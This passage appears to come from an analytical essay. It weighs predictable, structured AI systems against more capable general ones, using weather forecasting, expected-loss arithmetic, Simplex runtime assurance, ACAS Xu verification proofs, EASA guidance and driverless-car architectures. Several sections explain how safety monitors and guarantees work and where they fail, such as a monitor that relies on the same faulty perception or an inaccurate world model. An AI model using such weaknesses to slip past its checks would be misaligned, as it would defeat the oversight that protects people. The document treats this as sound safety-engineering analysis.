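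Sun and colleagues estimate that learned models also run 10,000 to 100,000 times faster. DeepMind's model produces a 15-day forecast in under a minute on one specialized chip, and now generates 1,000 scenarios per cyclone instead of 50. More scenarios make it easier to see unlikely but dangerous outcomes, if the model can produce them at all. They don't guarantee a realistic range, and *WeatherNext 3* (2026) reports that the newest version's scenarios for storm strength and size tend to be too similar to one another.

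Zhang and colleagues recommend running both kinds of model. The learned models in their study tended to make errors on the same records, so a second learned model is a weaker check than a numerical one. A large disagreement between the two kinds can warn a forecaster when neither forecast does so alone. Learned models can also reveal a numerical model's errors. In forecasts made twelve hours before London's record heat in July 2022, every member of ECMWF's ensemble was too cool, while the learned ensembles gave a substantial probability to temperatures near the true value. When the models disagree, a forecaster can prepare for the worse outcome without knowing which model is right. Running both takes little extra work at present, because most learned models need a numerical system to supply their starting state.

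Few other fields could copy this arrangement. Meteorologists have equations that remain valid in unprecedented weather, decades of global data, and a measured outcome for every forecast. They can also simulate unprecedented storms with numerical models and add the simulations to a learned model's training data, as both Sun's and Zhang's teams suggest. Nobody has equations for how a language model should treat a person, so there is no second system built on such equations to compare it with.

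Sun's method of withholding one kind of event from training and then testing the model on it needs no equations. A developer could use it wherever the training data can be sorted and the model retrained. Training the 25 copies of FourCastNet took roughly 17,000 A100 GPU-hours, so the method suits small models better than large language models.

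## When predictability is worth a loss of capability

Weather forecasters can run a numerical model and a learned one side by side, but most operators have to rely on one system. If the more predictable system makes more mistakes on ordinary inputs, the right choice depends on how often unfamiliar inputs arrive and how much harm the operator can avoid by recognizing them.

### Comparing expected losses

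Suppose a general-purpose system causes an accident on 0.1% of familiar inputs and 20% of unfamiliar ones. A structured system causes one on 0.3% of familiar inputs and, without intervention, on 20% of unfamiliar ones. But its operator knows where it fails well enough to flag 90% of the unfamiliar inputs and hand them to a person. Each handover is 1% as bad as an accident. The comparison ignores false alarms.

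The general system's expected loss on an unfamiliar input is 0.20. The structured system's is much lower:

0.1 × 0.20 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.029

The structured system therefore loses 0.002 more on each familiar input and saves 0.171 on each unfamiliar one. If u is the share of unfamiliar inputs, it is the better choice when

0.171u > 0.002(1 − u)

This holds once u exceeds 0.002/0.173, or about 1.2%.

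The operator of the general system can add a monitor, a separate program that flags unfamiliar inputs. If it catches 80% of them, the loss on an unfamiliar input falls to 0.2 × 0.20 + 0.8 × 0.01 = 0.048. The structured system's loss on such an input is now only 0.019 lower, so the threshold rises to 0.002/0.021, or about 9.5%. The table shows the expected loss per 10,000 inputs.

| Share of unfamiliar inputs | General | General with monitor | Structured |
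|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 30 | 15 | 33 |
| 5% | 110 | 34 | 43 |
| 20% | 408 | 104 | 82 |

The structured system is worth choosing only if its loss is lower than that of the general system with a monitor. At 5%, a developer who compared it with the general system alone would choose the structured system and incur a loss of 43, whereas the general system with a monitor would have a loss of 34. If the monitor also flagged 90%, the structured system would never be better, because the two would differ only in the structured system's extra errors on familiar inputs.

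The result depends on the loss from each handover. If that loss were 0.2, handing over an input would be as bad as letting the system try, so flagging would be worthless. That could happen in a fast-moving car with nobody ready to take the wheel. If the monitor also wrongly flagged about 22% of familiar inputs, the false alarms would cancel out the general system's advantage on familiar inputs.

The hardest numbers to obtain are the share of inputs that will be unfamiliar and the proportion of those that a monitor will catch. A monitor that flags 80% of foggy scenes may miss a new kind of vehicle. In Rocha and colleagues' experiment, disagreement between plain networks gave little warning of errors at unseen radii. A guaranteed property avoids this problem within its stated set of inputs.

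### Predictability ahead of performance

*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* argues that developers should prioritize predictability over performance. Its argument relies on the validity envelope, the set of conditions under which a predictor expects a system to work well enough. A system that fails in many situations can still be useful if its operator knows the envelope and rejects everything outside it. Users of a more accurate system with no known envelope are exposed to failures they can't predict.

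The paper measures unpredictability as the lowest average error that any predictor can achieve within given limits on data and computation. For example, if a system succeeds 70% of the time and nothing distinguishes its successes from its failures, the best predictor always predicts 0.7. Its average squared error is 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. A system that always fails is perfectly predictable, with an error of 0, so the paper recommends balancing predictability against performance instead of maximizing predictability alone.

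By the same measure, greater capability can make a system more predictable. If a system succeeds 99.9% of the time, a predictor that always gives a 0.999 chance of success has an average squared error of about 0.001. The argument for putting predictability ahead of capability is therefore strongest when a system fails often enough that it matters which inputs it fails on, as it may when inputs are unfamiliar.

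The argument also doesn't necessarily favor structured architectures. The predictor can be a separate model, trained on a record of the system's successes and failures, and it can use information the system never receives. This works with any architecture, although a predictor trained on past results may itself fail when conditions change.

### A trusted controller in reserve

Runtime assurance limits a system's actions, so nobody has to predict all of its behavior. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes a May 2016 case in which a student pilot passed out during a hard turn in an F-16. The aircraft dived from over 17,000 feet to less than 8,000 in under ten seconds. An automatic system detected that the aircraft was about to hit the ground, leveled its wings and pulled it up.

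The same arrangement can guard a neural network. In its simplest version, called the Simplex architecture, it has three parts, as *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) explains:

- A high-performance controller normally runs the system, but nobody has proved it safe.
- A simple safe controller can keep the system out of danger.
- A monitor decides when to switch from the first to the second.

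The monitor has to act before danger becomes unavoidable. A car driving toward a wall at speed v, with brakes that slow it at a rate a, needs a distance of v²/(2a) to stop. At 20 m/s with a = 5 m/s², that is 40 meters, so the safe controller must brake when the car is 40 meters away, plus a margin for delay. If the monitor waits until the car is 10 meters away at that speed, no controller can prevent the crash.

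This monitor checks whether the car could still stop, whatever the scene or the main controller's commands, so it doesn't have to recognize unfamiliar inputs. Hobbs and colleagues emphasize that the method works with any main controller. Engineers can enlarge or retrain that controller without repeating the safety proof. Because the predictable structure is in the surrounding system, the network keeps most of its capability.

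The method needs a backup action that stays safe. A ground vehicle can stop and an airplane can fly in circles, but many tasks have no such action. The monitor also needs accurate information. If it gets the distance to the wall from the same network that failed to detect the wall, it will fail too. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) addresses this by extending the approach from control to perception. Hobbs and colleagues add that runtime assurance doesn't remove the need for some confidence in the main controller.

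### What proofs established about collision avoidance

Aviation sets a safety standard that testing alone can hardly verify. According to Hobbs and colleagues, an "extremely improbable" failure in commercial aviation is one with a probability of 10⁻⁹, or about one failure in a billion flight hours. Researchers have therefore tried to prove properties of neural networks directly.

Their usual test case is an early version of ACAS Xu, a system that tells an unmanned aircraft how to avoid another aircraft, called the intruder. Its five possible outputs are "clear of conflict" and a weak or strong turn to the left or right. The original design looked up its advice in a table of more than 2 gigabytes. Engineers replaced the table with 45 small networks that together take up less than 3 megabytes.

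*Reluplex* (2017) presents a program that checks such networks, each of which has 300 ReLUs. For any given combination of active and inactive ReLUs, the network is a linear formula, and a program can determine whether any input breaks a given rule. There are 2³⁰⁰ combinations, far too many to try, but Reluplex can rule out large groups at once. If it finds no input that breaks the rule, the rule holds for every input in the stated range, barring rounding errors in the program's arithmetic.

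The researchers checked ten properties. Six held on every network tested, including two requiring that a network never output "clear of conflict" when the intruder is directly ahead. Another held on 41 networks, but the program ran out of time on the other four. It also timed out on a property of a single network. The program found violations of the last two properties. The researchers later judged one kind of violation acceptable, but the other was a real discrepancy with the original table. One proof about a single network took 50 hours. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) extends the method to convolutional networks, which are often used for images.

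These properties concern one output at a time, so a network can satisfy them and still steer an aircraft into a collision over several minutes. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, examined whole encounters. They started from every possible near-collision and worked backward one second at a time to check whether any could be reached from a normal starting position. They assumed perfect sensors, instant compliance with the advice and an intruder that flew straight.

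Even so, they usually found a collision in less than a minute. In one case, the aircraft was already moving away from the intruder's path, and the system turned it back into danger. Random testing was much less effective. In encounters where the aircraft started at different altitudes, 100 batches of 1.5 million simulations each averaged 0.07 near-collisions per batch, so at least 93 batches had none.

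Bak and Tran did prove safety under narrower conditions. The proof applies to a version that rounds its inputs before the networks receive them, which makes the whole system behave like a large table. The aircraft also had to fly at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. They found a collision in the original system at speeds between 950 and 1,000 feet per second. An operator could use 1,000 feet per second as a lower limit, but that is about 1,100 kilometers per hour, faster than an airliner.

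Rounding works with any network architecture and usually reduces performance only slightly. However, it requires a system with few inputs, because the number of combinations of rounded values grows exponentially with the number of inputs. It suits a controller that receives seven numbers but not one that receives a camera image.

Other results are also mixed. *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019) verified whole encounters for two simplified systems inspired by early versions of the real ones. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024) reports that researchers had proved a network for vertical avoidance correct in some special cases and incorrect in others. In the paper's example, the network gives a climbing aircraft an unsafe instruction to descend.

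### Guarantees and world models

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple and colleagues, 2024) proposes a general form of this approach with three components. A world model describes how the AI system affects its surroundings, a safety specification defines which outcomes are acceptable, and a verifier produces a quantitative guarantee that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The guarantee may be an upper limit on the probability of harm.

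A sound limit on a system's behavior would hold on unfamiliar inputs and even if the system had harmful goals, so nobody would have to predict which rule the network had learned. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* describes a simpler approach, which forecasts success directly from the input without modeling the outputs or their effects, but gives an estimate instead of a limit.

The main objection concerns the world model. Hobbs and colleagues note that real systems generally depart from their models, and that a large enough departure invalidates the guarantee. If the road is wet and the brakes slow the car by 2.5 meters per second each second instead of the assumed 5, a car that brakes 40 meters from the wall hits it at about 14 meters per second. The stopping calculation was correct only for the assumed braking rate. Likewise, Bak and Tran's proof doesn't cover an intruder that turns.

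*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* answers part of this objection. The world model doesn't need to be complete, and it can be designed to overestimate what might happen or to include several possible versions of the world. A monitor that allowed for wet roads would brake at 80 meters. But it would also interrupt the main controller unnecessarily on dry roads, so a wider guarantee may reduce capability somewhat.

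Allowing for more possibilities also works only if someone thinks to include them. A useful model of two aircraft needs only their positions, speeds and headings. A language model that advises millions of people affects what they believe and do, and nobody has a model of those effects with known error limits. The specification is also difficult, because "do not manipulate anyone" is imprecise, unlike "aircraft must stay 500 feet apart". The approach is therefore most convincing for physical systems with well-understood dynamics and for narrow properties of other systems.

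### What the European aviation regulator asks for

Regulators have to decide what evidence is enough when no complete proof exists. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency says in *EASA's Approach to Artificial Intelligence in Aviation* (2026) that applicants should state what a system is for and the conditions it will operate in, then provide evidence that it works reliably in those conditions. For machine learning, this includes showing that the data are representative, that the model generalizes and that it tolerates disturbances. Operators must watch for falling performance and changes in the data after deployment.

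These requirements concern evidence, so a developer could meet them with either a structured network or a general one, although structure might make the evidence easier to produce. EASA also says an AI tool may not need formal qualification if something else fully and independently verifies its outputs. Like the expected-loss comparison, this favors designs with a separate check.

The detailed rules are still proposals. EASA published the first set in November 2025, and public comments closed in March 2026. In September 2026, AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported that the agency had not yet responded to the comments and planned a second proposal for individual areas of aviation. EASA's June 2026 concept paper extended its technical guidance to reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and advanced automation. Some of these applications would operate with no human user present,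 so they could not use the easiest kind of handover, which is to that user.

### Modular and end-to-end driving

Self-driving cars seem to offer a direct test of whether structure helps. A modular system has separate parts for detecting objects, predicting their movement and planning a route. A pure end-to-end system uses one network to turn sensor data into driving commands. According to the review *Toward Fully Autonomous Driving* (2026), most deployed systems are still modular, partly because end-to-end systems are harder to debug and verify.

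*Driving Policy Transfer via Modularity and Abstraction* (2018) compared a modular driving system with other networks by training driving policies in simulation and testing them on a real vehicle. The modular system reached the end of the road in 82% of trials, or 100% when its training data had also been varied. The best of the other networks reached it in 27%. But the modular system's perception component had been trained on real street images, so real roads were closer to its training data. The experiment doesn't separate the benefit of modules from the benefit of those images.

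The case for end-to-end driving is that people can't write down everything a driver needs to know. *A Debate About the Soul of Autonomous Driving* reproduces a post by Tesla's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, who argues that human values are easier to learn from data than to codify, and that the boundaries between perception, prediction and planning are poorly defined. For example, if the perception module reports only a pedestrian's position and speed, the planner can't account for the person looking at a phone. *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (2026) likewise describes end-to-end systems as more adaptable in complex situations, but modular ones as more transparent.

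Waymo, which operates driverless taxis, argues the opposite. Its software chief, Srikanth Thirumalai, told Axios that pure end-to-end systems could not meet the company's safety standard at its scale. *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (Axios, 2026) notes that the standards Waymo recommends would also favor Waymo, and that the debate remains open.

We can't answer this question from the companies' records, because their systems differ in too many ways. Waymo uses cameras, lidar (which measures distance with lasers), radar and detailed maps, while Tesla relies on cameras. If one company's cars crash less often, the reason could be a sensor that works in the dark or a map that shows a hidden junction. When a human driver can intervene, the crash record also reflects the car and driver together, and may leave out failures that the driver corrected.

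Even the architectures differ less than the dispute suggests. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* explains that "end-to-end" describes a way of training. Waymo's system has three large modules, but training sends error signals through all of them. Waymo's rival Wayve presents its design as a single model, but the company's diagram includes a "safety expert sub-system".

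Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) says that the company replaced many specialized modules with a few larger models because the old system became impossible to maintain. It kept a separate validation layer that checks every planned path against physical limits and traffic laws. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) adds that the main model outputs explicit objects and road features alongside its learned representations, so engineers have something to check while the car is driving. The design resembles runtime assurance, but Waymo describes the validation layer as AI-based, and by the inference-path rule any learned part of it has its own limits.

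Direct tests of behavior may be more informative than labels such as "modular". *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) edited 246 driving scenes with a pedestrian nearby and measured how end-to-end and related systems changed their plans. When the pedestrian was on the planned path, only 1.9% of responses were genuine avoidance. One kind of system looked safe because it planned to travel only a short distance. Benchmark rank didn't reveal these differences. The tests used recorded scenes, in which the car's actions have no consequences, so they don't measure how often these systems would hit someone.

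### Built-in knowledge and scale

Wayve and Tesla support their approach with an argument that applies well beyond driving. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) concludes from 70 years of AI research that general methods that make use of computation win by a large margin. For example, the chess program that defeated world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to build in human understanding of the game. Because computation keeps getting cheaper, a simpler method may overtake a carefully designed one within a few years. Researchers often assume instead that they will have a fixed amount of computation, which makes adding human knowledge look like the best way to improve a system.

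Scale could remove the case for structure in the expected-loss comparison. Suppose a larger general model causes accidents on 10% of unfamiliar inputs instead of 20%, and the monitor still catches 80% of them. Its loss on an unfamiliar input is 0.2 × 0.10 + 0.8 × 0.01 = 0.028, slightly below the structured system's 0.029, so the general system would be better whatever the share of unfamiliar inputs. A developer who spent years on the structured system might find that a general one had overtaken it by the time it was finished.

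However, Sutton's argument is about performance, and a system can become more accurate without its remaining failures becoming easier to locate. The chess example is also weaker evidence against structure than it seems. A search program needs the exact rules of chess to generate legal moves. Search beat built-in strategy, which was only approximately right. An exact constraint, such as a limit on motor commands, doesn't become wrong when computers get faster, although larger models may make it less useful. The lesson therefore counts most heavily against structure that encodes people's guesses about how to solve a task.

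### When the cautious choice causes harm

A less capable system can cause harm by failing at its task. A collision-avoidance system that never gave advice would be perfectly predictable, but it wouldn't prevent any collisions. A forecaster who used only the numerical weather model would give people about a day less warning of a cyclone. EASA notes that some AI applications bring safety improvements that conventional methods can't achieve, so rejecting them also allows accidents they would have prevented.

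Waymo reports that its cars have less than a tenth as many crashes with serious injuries as human drivers. Suppose a fully understood alternative had a fifth as many. It would still be much safer than a human driver, but choosing it over a system with a tenth as many would double the number of serious crashes, and being able to explain each crash would not help the additional victims or their families.

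Averages can also make the structured system look worse than it is, because some failures do more harm than others. For example, a fault shared by every car in a fleet could cause many crashes on the same day. Suppose an error on an unfamiliar input does ten times as much harm as one on a familiar input. The general system with its monitor has an expected loss of 0.408 on each unfamiliar input, compared with 0.209 for the structured system. The share of unfamiliar inputs above which the structured system is better falls from 9.5% to about 1%. A structured system that makes more everyday mistakes can therefore be the better choice even when unfamiliar inputs are rare, if its operator can recognize more of the dangerous ones.
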